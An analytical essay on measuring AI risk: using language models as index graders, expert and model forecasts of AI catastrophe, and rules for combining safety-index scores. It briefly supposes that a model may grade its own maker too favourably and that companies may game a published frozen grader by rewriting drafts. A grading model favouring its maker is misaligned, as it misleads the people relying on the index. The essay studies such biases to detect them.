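*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) used four models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, to score the power of the state and of civil society in 12 countries, mostly decade by decade and going back to 1789 for some countries. For each period, the model first listed the main events and then gave scores from 0 to 10 under a fixed rubric. The roughly 1,600 requests cost about $15 and took a few hours.

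The models agreed fairly well with one another about changes between periods, with an alpha of about 0.7. Their agreement with V-Dem on these changes was much less consistent. For civil society, the rank correlation between Claude Opus 4.8's changes and V-Dem's was 0.66 for China, 0.21 for the United Kingdom and -0.30 for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, though the last figure is based on only six periods.

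Songhori included the model's earlier scores in each new prompt. This smooths a country's scores over time, but one early mistake can affect all the later ones. An AI index should instead have the model grade each file in a separate conversation.

As with experts, a constant bias wouldn't distort the trend. But the biases that Weidmann and colleagues found were stronger in difficult cases. Suppose a model scores a company 0.1 points too high when its file is clear and 0.5 points too high when its file is vague. If the company's true score stays at 2.0 while its file becomes vaguer, the model's score would rise from 2.1 to 2.5.

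Rescoring can help to measure the effect of changed evidence, though it doesn't remove it. The Future of Life Institute could have a frozen model grade xAI's winter 2025 file twice, with and without the survey answers. The difference between the two grades would suggest how much of xAI's later fall from D to F came from skipping the survey.

### Why a frozen model can still mislead

A model's training text includes the same news and commentary that experts read, so the model may have absorbed the same public mood. Freezing the model keeps that mood constant between editions, but the mood may still affect grades for some years more than others. If journalists wrote hopefully about AI companies in 2023 and gloomily in 2026, a model may grade a file lower just because the file mentions 2026. This is a bigger problem when the model answers from memory, because its only evidence about each year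 is what people wrote about that year.

Hindsight is another risk, since the model may have learned what a company did after the file's date, or the index's published grades. An older model avoids some of this. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025), which uses layoffs in the American government as its case study, argues that models can provide a snapshot from before an event, which an expert panel cannot supply afterwards. But older models are usually worse graders, so an organiser might use one only to check a newer model's results.

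Changing the language model that grades countries can change their scores even when the countries themselves have not changed. GPT-6 Luna scored the same countries in the same year about 0.19 of a grade higher than GPT-4o did. An index that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Luna would therefore show a false worldwide improvement in democracy. Switching from Llama-3.1 to Qwen3.8-27B would lower scores by 0.67 of a grade.

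Organisers may not know when a model has been updated. JEV's maker publishes no record of changes, so Denney and DiGiuseppe couldn't tell whether the model had changed while they were using it. It is safer to use a model with downloadable weights and keep a copy. When organisers replace that model, they should use the new one to regrade every past edition.

Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same request. Luna repeated its answer only 95% to 97% of the time under settings meant to minimise randomness. The organiser should therefore run each file several times and publish how much the answers vary.

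The conflict of interest is harder to avoid, because the index grades the companies that make many of the best models. A company could deliberately train its model to favour the company's policies. It could also do so unintentionally, if the model picks up the company's idea of good safety practice in training and gives higher grades to documents that reflect it. A model trained to avoid boasting about its maker might instead grade it too low.

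A published, frozen grader is also easy to game. A company could run it on drafts of its safety framework and keep rewriting until the grade rises, without changing anything it does. Keeping the prompt secret until grading ends would help a little, but the prompt has to become public eventually for outsiders to check the results.

### Checking the models against each other and against people

The organiser can test for favouritism by using models from several companies, preferably including one that the index doesn't grade. These are invented grades:

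| Grader | Company A | Average of the other companies | Company A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's model | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Company B's model | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Model from an ungraded company | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Company A's model gives every company slightly higher grades, so comparing Company A's lead over the other companies is better than comparing the grades themselves. That lead is 0.4 points larger under Company A's model than under the other two models. The organiser can then repeat the grading with company names hidden. If the extra lead disappears, the name probably caused it. If it remains, the model may have identified the company from the text, or its grades may reflect its maker's views on safety.

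The simplest remedy is to leave out each model's grades for its own maker. Company A would then lose its most generous grader, so the organiser should first adjust for differences in strictness among the models.

Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 where a score decides whether a company may deploy a system. Songhori's four models reached an alpha of 0.68 on changes in state power, just short of the lower standard. As Caban notes, scores can agree and still be distorted. Models trained on much the same text, for example, can share errors.

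For this reason, experts should also grade a random sample of the files. The organiser can use their grades to correct the models' average:

*corrected average = models' average for all files + average of (experts' grade - models' grade) in the sample*

Suppose each edition has 54 files, one for each of nine companies in six domains. The models' average grade is 1.6 in both editions. Experts grade 20 files from each edition, and their grades average 0.1 points below the models' in the first and 0.3 below in the second. The corrected averages are 1.5 and 1.3, which suggests a fall of 0.2 that the models' grades did not show.

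If the gap between experts and models typically varies by 0.5 points from file to file, this estimate has a typical error of about 0.13, so the fall could still be due to chance. Grading 40 files from each edition would reduce the error to about 0.06. That is a lot of work, but less than having experts regrade everything.

The same experts should grade both samples in one sitting, with the files mixed together. Otherwise the correction would bring back the changes in standards that the frozen model was supposed to remove.

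Human graders should finish before seeing the models' grades. V-Dem may soon face this problem. Maerz and Weidmann's *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)* outlines a pilot in which a model with web access gives coders background information, with references, and provisional scores to verify. The pilot is meant to prepare for an experiment during the coding of the dataset's next version. V-Dem's coders don't currently record the facts behind their scores, so this approach could make the data much easier to check. But coders who start from a provisional score may stay close to it, and the model's judgment would then influence the human ratings. Giving some coders the background information without the provisional scores would show how large this influence is.

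## Forecasts and indices of AI risk to society

An index of the danger that AI poses to society has only one case to grade, the whole world. V-Dem's defenders could answer the charge of coder drift by pointing to the many countries whose scores had not clearly changed. An AI risk index has no such comparison, so if experts grade the world as more dangerous than last year, nobody can check whether they have simply become stricter. Likewise, when one expert gives a worse grade than another, there are no other cases to help tell whether that expert sees more danger or has a stricter standard.

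No AI catastrophe has happened, so events so far have not contradicted either an expert who puts the chance at 1% or one who puts it at 20%.

Organisers can partly make up for having only one case by dividing the world into smaller cases, such as separate risks or industries, or by having experts rate invented worlds, much as coders rate vignettes. The missing track record is harder to make up for.

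### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known index of danger to the whole world is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, an American non-profit, has published since 1947. Midnight stands for global catastrophe. In January 2026 the Bulletin's Science and Security Board moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been, and it was still there in the Bulletin's November 2026 issue.

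AI is one of many reasons the board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives for moving the Doomsday Clock four seconds closer to midnight. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) also cites three conflicts involving nuclear powers, the coming end of the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, record temperatures and the spread of autocracy. On AI, it mentions disinformation, the possible use of AI to design new pathogens, and the American government's decision to revoke an order on AI safety. A companion statement, *Disruptive technologies* (2026), adds the risk of relying too heavily on AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, even if a human always makes the final choice. The board gives no separate figure for AI, so readers can't tell how much AI contributed to the move.

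The board sets the clock by judgment rather than calculation. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the board decides whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in previous years. Small biases can add up under this rule. A board that moved the clock two seconds too far every year would be 20 seconds off after a decade, and nothing in the method would correct the error.

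The Doomsday Clock's settings of seven minutes to midnight in 1947 and 85 seconds in 2026 also come from different people assessing different sets of risks. One editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, set the clock until he died in 1973, when the board took over. Climate change became a formal part of the assessment only in 2007.

A second on the Doomsday Clock also does not correspond to any amount of risk. The Swiss business school IMD started its own AI Safety Clock at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024 and had moved it to 20 minutes a year later. Nobody can say whether that nine-minute move is a bigger change than the Bulletin's four-second one. Bronson calls the Doomsday Clock a symbol meant to remind people that the fate of the world is in their hands, and it works better as a reminder than as a measure of risk.

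### Asking for probabilities

Forecasts expressed as probabilities at least have a unit. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons, read one another's anonymous answers, and rate again. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would cause by late 2030. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody adds new safeguards. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities such as skill at deception or weapons design.

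The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Each month LEAP surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, as well as superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions. In September 2026 the institute added a dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), on which language models make the forecasts. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the dashboard, which uses the four highest-scoring models on an index of AI capabilities, with at most one from each model family.

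| Project | Who judges | How it combines answers | What counts as a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | 272 experts | Mean after three rounds | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | 21.5% (dangerous capabilities only) | not asked |
| LEAP | Panel of experts | Median | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 0.3% | 2% |
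| AIRO | Four language models | Median | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.47% | 6% |

Most of the gap between 21.5% and 0.3% probably comes from the definitions. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, and $100 billion in losses is a far lower threshold. Another LEAP question, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, allows a closer comparison. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

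The Delphi experts gave a higher figure for a single risk, even though their death threshold was 20,000 times higher and their deadline slightly earlier. But they could also count intangible harms, such as a global collapse of democracy, and a few very high answers raise a mean more than a median. It is hard to say how much of the difference reflects real disagreement.

The Delphi figures are also hard to combine. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 89%. If they overlapped completely, it would be about 22%. Saeri and colleagues note that the risks do overlap (an AI that helps make a bioweapon belongs under at least two of them), but the experts didn't estimate the combined chance.

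MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That conclusion depends on the percentages being roughly right, but the study itself warns that they "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

AIRO also has panel turnover, because new models replace the old ones they overtake. The four models' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). If a model that gave the same estimate as Astra replaced Opus 5, the median would rise from 6% to at least 6.75% without any news about the world.

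### Cooke's classical model

When experts disagree, an organiser can give more weight to those who have proved accurate. The best-known method for this is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. For each quantity they give a median and a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the true value lies below the range and a 5% chance that it lies above.

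Each expert then gets two scores. Calibration measures whether the true answers fall where the expert expected. In the long run, a well-calibrated expert will find 5% of them below the range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. Call these expected shares *p* and the actual shares *s*. The distance between them is:

*D = Σ s ln(s / p)*

With *N* questions, the calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Cooke approximates it by the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*ND*.

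Informativeness rewards narrow ranges. If *r* is the share of all plausible answers that each of the four intervals covers, then:

*informativeness = Σ p ln(p / r)*

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times informativeness, and it is zero if calibration falls below a cutoff.

Suppose three experts answer ten calibration questions whose plausible answers run from 0 to 100. The cutoff is 0.05, and the informativeness scores are for ranges centred on 50.

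| Expert | Width of 90% range | True answers below, in the lower part, in the upper part, above | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 20 | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.15 | 86% |
| Farid | 10 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0% |
| Hana | 60 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 14% |

Six of the ten answers fell outside Farid's ranges, although he sounds the most precise. Hana's ranges always contained the answer but were too wide to show much about where it was. If Elena, Farid and Hana put the chance of a deadly AI accident by 2030 at 10%, 60% and 20%, averaging their estimates with equal weights gives 30%, while using Cooke's weights gives 11%.

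The evidence for these weights is fairly good, though not conclusive. *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, a 2017 paper by Abigail Colson and Cooke, reviewed 33 professional studies. It calculated weights from most of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by informativeness. The performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but somewhat less well calibrated. However, Cooke developed both the method and the measure, and an earlier check by the decision analyst Robert Clemen found no clear advantage on questions held back from the weighting.

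An AI panel could easily find calibration questions, such as next year's benchmark scores or reported losses from cybercrime. But the weights only help if experts who do well on those questions also do well on the questions of interest.

### What debate and wording did to the estimates

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, tested whether debate would bring forecasters' estimates closer together. It rewarded 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. At the end, the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing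 a tenth of humanity by 2100, about half their estimate for nuclear weapons.

The institute then gave a smaller group of 22 people more time. Participants spent 25 to 100 hours on the project and could summarise each other's arguments well. The worried participants still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A lack of discussion therefore doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

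The wording of a question can affect experts' forecasts more than debate does. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. When the question specified that the cause would be humans' inability to control AI, the median was 10%, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome.

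Their forecasts of when AI would overtake people were even less consistent. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2116. The public's answers depended even more on how the question was presented. In a survey connected to the XPT, the public's median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events beside the question.

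LEAP has also had a wording problem. One question asked panelists what percentage of the panel would later choose each of three scenarios for AI progress. The institute first reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities, but agreed to correct this after a reader objected.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did.

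| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general. They expected direct air capture plants to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide in 2024 as the plants did, and green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was.

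Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical forecaster was no more accurate than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, to roughly the level of the simple rules.

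Later results also show forecasters underestimating AI progress. In a study of biological risk, most experts expected that AI would not outperform a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but it had done so by April 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that LEAP's panelists raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026.

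Language models now answer ordinary forecasting questions about as well as the best people. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance, compared with 20 points a year earlier. This is a good reason to take AIRO's short-term forecasts seriously. But Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still don't know how far this skill carries over to less conventional questions, such as what would happen if some other event came first. AIRO asks several questions of that kind, and its main questions run to 2100.

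### Does near-term accuracy justify trust in long-range estimates?

There is a reasonable case that accuracy on short-term questions helps predict accuracy on long-term ones. Forecasting skill is real, since the XPT's participants were far more accurate than the public, and someone who is badly overconfident about next year is unlikely to be well calibrated about 2050. People who misjudged the speed of AI progress also have reason to revise their risk estimates, which depend on that speed. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

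This argument has limits. Suppose that slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities. An expert who gives rapid progress a 25% chance should put the overall risk at 2%. If the expert then doubles that chance to 50%, the overall risk rises to 3%. That is a large change for one person, but small compared with the gap between the 20% and 0.12% estimates of the two groups that debated each other. Most of their disagreement must be about something other than speed, such as whether very capable AI would be hard to control, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that.

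In the XPT, the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, so neither the worried nor the sceptical have been noticeably more accurate so far. This could change as more questions are answered, since only 38 have been, and many of those were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen.

Experts gave the four AI results in the table higher probabilities than superforecasters did. If the results were independent, the experts' forecasts would fit the outcomes about 65 times better than the superforecasters' did. But all four results reflect the same general improvement in language models, so together they are closer to a single observation, and each result alone favours the experts by a factor of only two to four. Weighting forecasters by such results could also give the most influence to the heads of AI companies,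 who had the best record on the speed of AI progress in Todd's comparison and have a commercial interest in the answer.

Waiting for the outcome will not help much either. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the worried group put it at 20%. If none occurs, the evidence will favour the sceptics by a factor of only 1.25 (0.9988 divided by 0.8). A catastrophe would favour the worried group by a factor of 167, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

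An organiser can use the accuracy of near-term forecasts to identify careless or overconfident experts, and to correct a panel that keeps underestimating progress. But that accuracy is not yet a good reason to prefer one careful forecaster's estimate of catastrophic risk to another's. The organiser should publish the spread of long-range estimates as well as the median.

### A dashboard beside the judged score

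An index of societal risk could publish questions with checkable answers beside its experts' overall judgement. LEAP already asks several suitable ones.

| Part of the dashboard | Example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions due within a year | Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 (experts forecast $25 billion with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress) | Which experts are accurate, and whether the panel errs in one direction | Whether the panel is right about catastrophe |
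| Warning events | An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | Whether serious harm has begun | Whether much worse harm is coming, or whether a quiet year was luck |
| Long-range risk in fixed scenarios | Chance of catastrophe by 2050 with slow and with rapid progress | Whether experts changed their minds about anything besides speed | Whether the new estimates are more accurate |
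| Judged score | Experts' grade for how well society is prepared | Changes that nobody thought to write a question about | Whether society or the experts' standards changed |

Because the text of the scenarios stays the same, they serve part of the purpose of a vignette. In the earlier example, an expert's overall estimate rose from 2% to 3% because rapid progress seemed more likely. It would also have risen to 3% if the expert had kept the probability of rapid progress at 25% but raised the risk in that scenario from 5% to 9%. Only the scenario estimates show whether the expert now considers rapid progress more likely or more dangerous.

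The organiser should choose near-term questions whose answers would change experts' minds. Suppose an expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and gives a 20% chance that some warning sign appears by 2030. The expert would raise the risk estimate to 6% if the sign appeared and lower it to 1% if it didn't, so the question is informative. These numbers are consistent because the weighted average of the two revised estimates (0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1%) equals the current 2%. If it didn't, the expert would have to change at least one of the numbers.

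The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find such questions. Based on estimates from eight superforecasters, the resulting questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The factor of nine is very uncertain with so few judges, but interviews seem a better way to choose questions than popularity.

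Questions with checkable answers can still leave out important events. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models. A reader who saw only "not yet" on the dashboard would miss one of the year's most important government actions on AI, so the organiser should list near misses next to the official answers.

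The answers to some forecasting questions also depend on expert judgement. LEAP asks how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will class as authoritarian in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that the number will rise from two to at least four. But the Democracy Index relies partly on experts' ratings, so stricter raters could raise the number without any change in a country's government. For questions like this, the organiser should name a second source in advance, preferably one based on countable facts, and report whether the two sources agree.

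## Weights and rules for combining indicators

An organiser who wants one number from several grades needs a rule for combining them. The rule determines whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, so two organisers with identical data but different rules can rank the same companies in opposite orders.

### Three rules and three rankings

Suppose two companies get grades on the American scale for how well they test their models and how well they control who uses them.

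| | Testing | Controls | Average | Geometric mean | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Milden | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Harrow wins under the first rule, ties under the second and loses under the third.

- An additive rule takes a weighted average, *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂*. A point gained in one area makes up for a fixed loss in another, however bad the other area already is.
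- A multiplicative rule, such as the geometric mean *x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂*, makes weakness harder to offset, and a zero in any area makes the whole score zero. This suits areas that depend on each other. Excellent tests do little good if nobody can stop a release.
- A weakest-link rule takes the lowest grade, so nothing offsets it. This suits something like computer security, where an attacker needs only one way in.

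The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) points out that weights in the first two rules are trade-offs, although people usually choose them to express importance. The choice of rule also changes incentives. Under the average, Harrow gains 0.15 by raising either grade by 0.3. Under the geometric mean, the same improvement gains it 0.28 for controls but 0.07 for testing, so it has more reason to work on its controls, the weaker area.

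### V-Dem's compromise

V-Dem's electoral democracy index combines five components, each between 0 and 1. In simplified notation:

*index = ½ × (O × S × C × A × E) + ½ × (O/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + E/4)*

*O* stands for elected officials, *S* for suffrage, *C* for clean elections, *A* for freedom of association and *E* for freedom of expression. Elected officials and suffrage get half the weight of the others in the additive part because a country can score well on them just by having the right formal institutions.

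Coppedge and colleagues give reasons for both multiplying the components and adding them. Multiplying makes sense because universal suffrage is worth little if the government bans opposition candidates. Adding makes sense because the components can also partly replace one another. Switzerland restricted the vote until 1971, but people without the vote could still protest, join associations and read independent media, unlike people in Mussolini's Italy. V-Dem found no strong reason to prefer either argument, so it gives them equal weight.

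Scores on V-Dem's index correlate at 0.94 to 0.99 with scores from several alternative formulas, including pure addition and pure multiplication. This is reassuring about broad comparisons between countries, but the choice of formula can still have a large effect on the size of a decline. Suppose one country scores 0.9 on every component and another scores 0.5. If freedom of expression falls by 0.3 in both, a weighted average falls by 0.075 in both, while V-Dem's index falls by 0.14 in the first country and 0.05 in the second. If coders everywhere became stricter by the same amount, the index would therefore fall more in some countries than in others.

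*Should We Care More About Data Aggregation* (2019) found that the choice of rule for combining indicators systematically changed the democracy scores of the most and least democratic countries. These differences significantly changed the results of statistical analyses that used the scores.

V-Dem set an exponent in the formula for its broader indices, such as liberal democracy, by first deciding what one case should score. It decided that a country with 0.5 for electoral democracy and a perfect 1 for liberal institutions should get 0.5 overall, and chose the exponent that produces that result. An AI index could use the same approach. Under the AI Safety Index's current rule, a company with a B in five domains and an F in Existential Safety would average 2.5, a C+. An organiser who thinks that grade is too generous would need a different rule.

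### The criticism of unexplained rules

V-Dem's explanations respond to a criticism that the political scientists Munck and Verkuilen made in 2002. They divided the construction of an index into defining the concept, measuring its parts and combining them, and concluded that even the best democracy indices had important weaknesses in at least one of these tasks. A rule for combining scores needs to be justified by the concept being measured, because the rule determines which countries count as similar.

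Munck criticised Freedom House more harshly in a later book, accusing it of "blatant disregard of the challenge of aggregation", as quoted by Global Integrity. Freedom House adds up the scores on its 25 questions, so a point lost on any question lowers the total by the same amount. Weighting the questions equally may be defensible, but the choice needs to be justified.

The same criticism applies to the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute weights the index's six domains equally, which is still a choice, but gives no reason for doing so. Each domain makes up 17% of the score. If every indicator counted equally instead, Information Sharing, which has 10 of the 37 indicators, would make up 27% and Existential Safety 11%.

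### Testing how much the rule matters

The OECD's handbook, written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends two related tests for any composite index. In an uncertainty analysis, the organiser lists the choices that could reasonably have gone another way and recalculates the index under the alternatives. These include:

- dropping individual indicators;
- allowing for errors in the data;
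- filling in missing values differently;
- putting indicators on a common scale in another way;
- changing the weights or the rule for combining them.

The organiser then publishes the range of scores or ranks for each case. A sensitivity analysis shows which choices cause that range by estimating how much of the variation would disappear if one choice were fixed.

The AI Safety Index's published letter grades are enough for a small version of this. The table shows the grades converted to numbers on the institute's scale. In the fourth row, one domain has half the weight, and the other half is divided equally among the other five.

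| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.05 (Meta) |
| Geometric mean | 2.45 | 2.05 | 1.87 | 0 |
| Weakest domain | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Half the weight on Existential Safety | 2.05 | 1.78 | 1.57 | 0.63 (Meta) |
| Every indicator counts equally | 2.68 | 2.19 | 2.10 | 1.06 (Meta) |
| Information Sharing left out | 2.40 | 1.98 | 1.80 | 1.00 (Meta) |

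A sensitivity analysis can vary both the rule for combining scores and the weight on Existential Safety. When Existential Safety gets a sixth of the weight, Anthropic scores 2.55 with an average and 2.45 with a geometric mean. When it gets half, the scores are 2.05 and 1.90. The weight accounts for about 94% of the variation among these four scores and the rule for about 5%.

### Letters and published scores

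The plain averages in the table are lower than the published scores for all nine companies (Anthropic's, for example, is 2.55 instead of 2.66). The institute seems to round down when it assigns letters, so converting them back into numbers loses part of each grade.

The loss is largest for an F, which can stand for anything from 0 to just under 0.7. Mistral has five Fs and a D-. Its published score of 0.33 means its six domain scores add up to about 2. The D- accounts for less than 1 of that, so the five Fs must average at least 0.2.

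The zeros under the geometric mean are therefore partly an artefact of rounding scores to letter grades. Meta's only F is in Existential Safety. If the score behind it is exactly 0, Meta's geometric mean is 0, but if it is 0.1, the geometric mean is about 0.8. An organiser using this rule should calculate it from unrounded scores, and should decide beforehand whether any single failure is bad enough to reduce the overall score to 0.

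The tie between Anthropic and OpenAI under the weakest-domain rule also comes from rounding. Both have a D+ in Existential Safety, but the institute reports that Anthropic leads every domain except Risk Assessment, so Anthropic's unrounded score in that domain must be higher.

### What survives every rule

No choice of weights can reverse the order of the top three companies, though some can produce ties. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's grade is higher than each of the other six companies' grades in every domain.

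The one exception in the unrounded scores is Risk Assessment, where OpenAI leads. Both companies have a C+ there, so the gap must be under 0.4. Even with a gap that large, Risk Assessment would need about 57% of the weight, with the rest split equally, to put OpenAI first.

The order lower in the ranking depends on the weights. Meta is fourth in the published ranking, but Alibaba Cloud did better in Current Harms (C- against Meta's D-). When scores are calculated from the letter grades, Alibaba Cloud overtakes Meta once Current Harms gets about 39% of the weight, which someone who cares mostly about present-day harm might well choose. Alibaba Cloud also passes Z.ai if unweighted averages of the letter grades are used instead of the published scores.

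The grades also change with the weights and the combining rule. Anthropic gets a C+ under the plain average, a B- with half the weight on Information Sharing, a C with half the weight on Existential Safety, and a D+ under the weakest-domain rule. It is therefore much safer to conclude that Anthropic ranks first than that it deserves a C+.

### Weights inside the reviewers' heads

These calculations take the domain grades as given, but each reviewer has combined several indicators into each grade using private weights. Suppose two reviewers agree that a company deserves a B (3 points) for its benchmark results and a D (1 point) for its handling of incidents. One gives the benchmarks 80% of the weight and arrives at 2.6, while the other gives them 20% and arrives at 1.4. The second reviewer would seem stricter to anyone who saw only these grades, even though the two differ only in their weights.

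Anthropic would probably still rank first under different private weights. It leads OpenAI by 0.38 points, so reviewers who cared more about military use would have to cut its Current Harms grade by about 2.3 points, from a B- to roughly an F, to erase that lead. But the gaps between lower-ranked companies are much smaller.

The OECD describes a simple way to make such weights visible, called budget allocation. Each expert distributes a fixed number of points among the indicators, giving more to those they consider most important. The method works best with at most 10 to 12 indicators, and the AI Safety Index's largest domain has 10. Reviewers could set their weights this way before they see the evidence, and depart from them afterwards if they give a written reason.

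### Counting the same thing twice

When two indicators measure the same thing, it counts toward the index with their combined weight. Some domains of the AI Safety Index overlap in this way. Companies earn credit under Information Sharing for answering the institute's survey, and their answers also serve as evidence in other domains. Meta and Google DeepMind, for instance, used the survey to share details of whistleblowing policies that they had not published. Reviewers also gave some companies slightly higher Safety Frameworks grades for signing safety commitments, which have their own indicators under Information Sharing.

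A high correlation between two indicators is not enough to show double counting. The OECD gives an example from one index, where the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88 but arguably measured different things. Similarly, a careful AI company will probably do well on both testing and governance, and both deserve to count. To find double counting, the organiser has to check whether the same fact raises both grades.

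### Rewarding disclosure instead of safety

Disclosure has some value for safety because it lets outsiders check a company's work, but it can be a poor substitute for good practice. A company that runs a dangerous system and describes it candidly could score higher on disclosure than a cautious competitor that publishes little. In the AI Safety Index, leaving out the Information Sharing domain lowers the top three companies' averages by 0.12 to 0.15 points. Disclosure affects the scores more than this difference suggests, because reviewers also rely on it in the other domains.

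Benchmark results are also only a proxy for safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for well-known risks. It also warns that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm the model causes. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished degrees of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels.

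Letter grades raise the same difficulty. A company with a B and a D ties with one that has two Cs only because the American scale spaces B, C and D equally. If the step from D to C is a larger improvement in safety than the step from C to B, the company with two Cs is safer.

### What happens when a score matters

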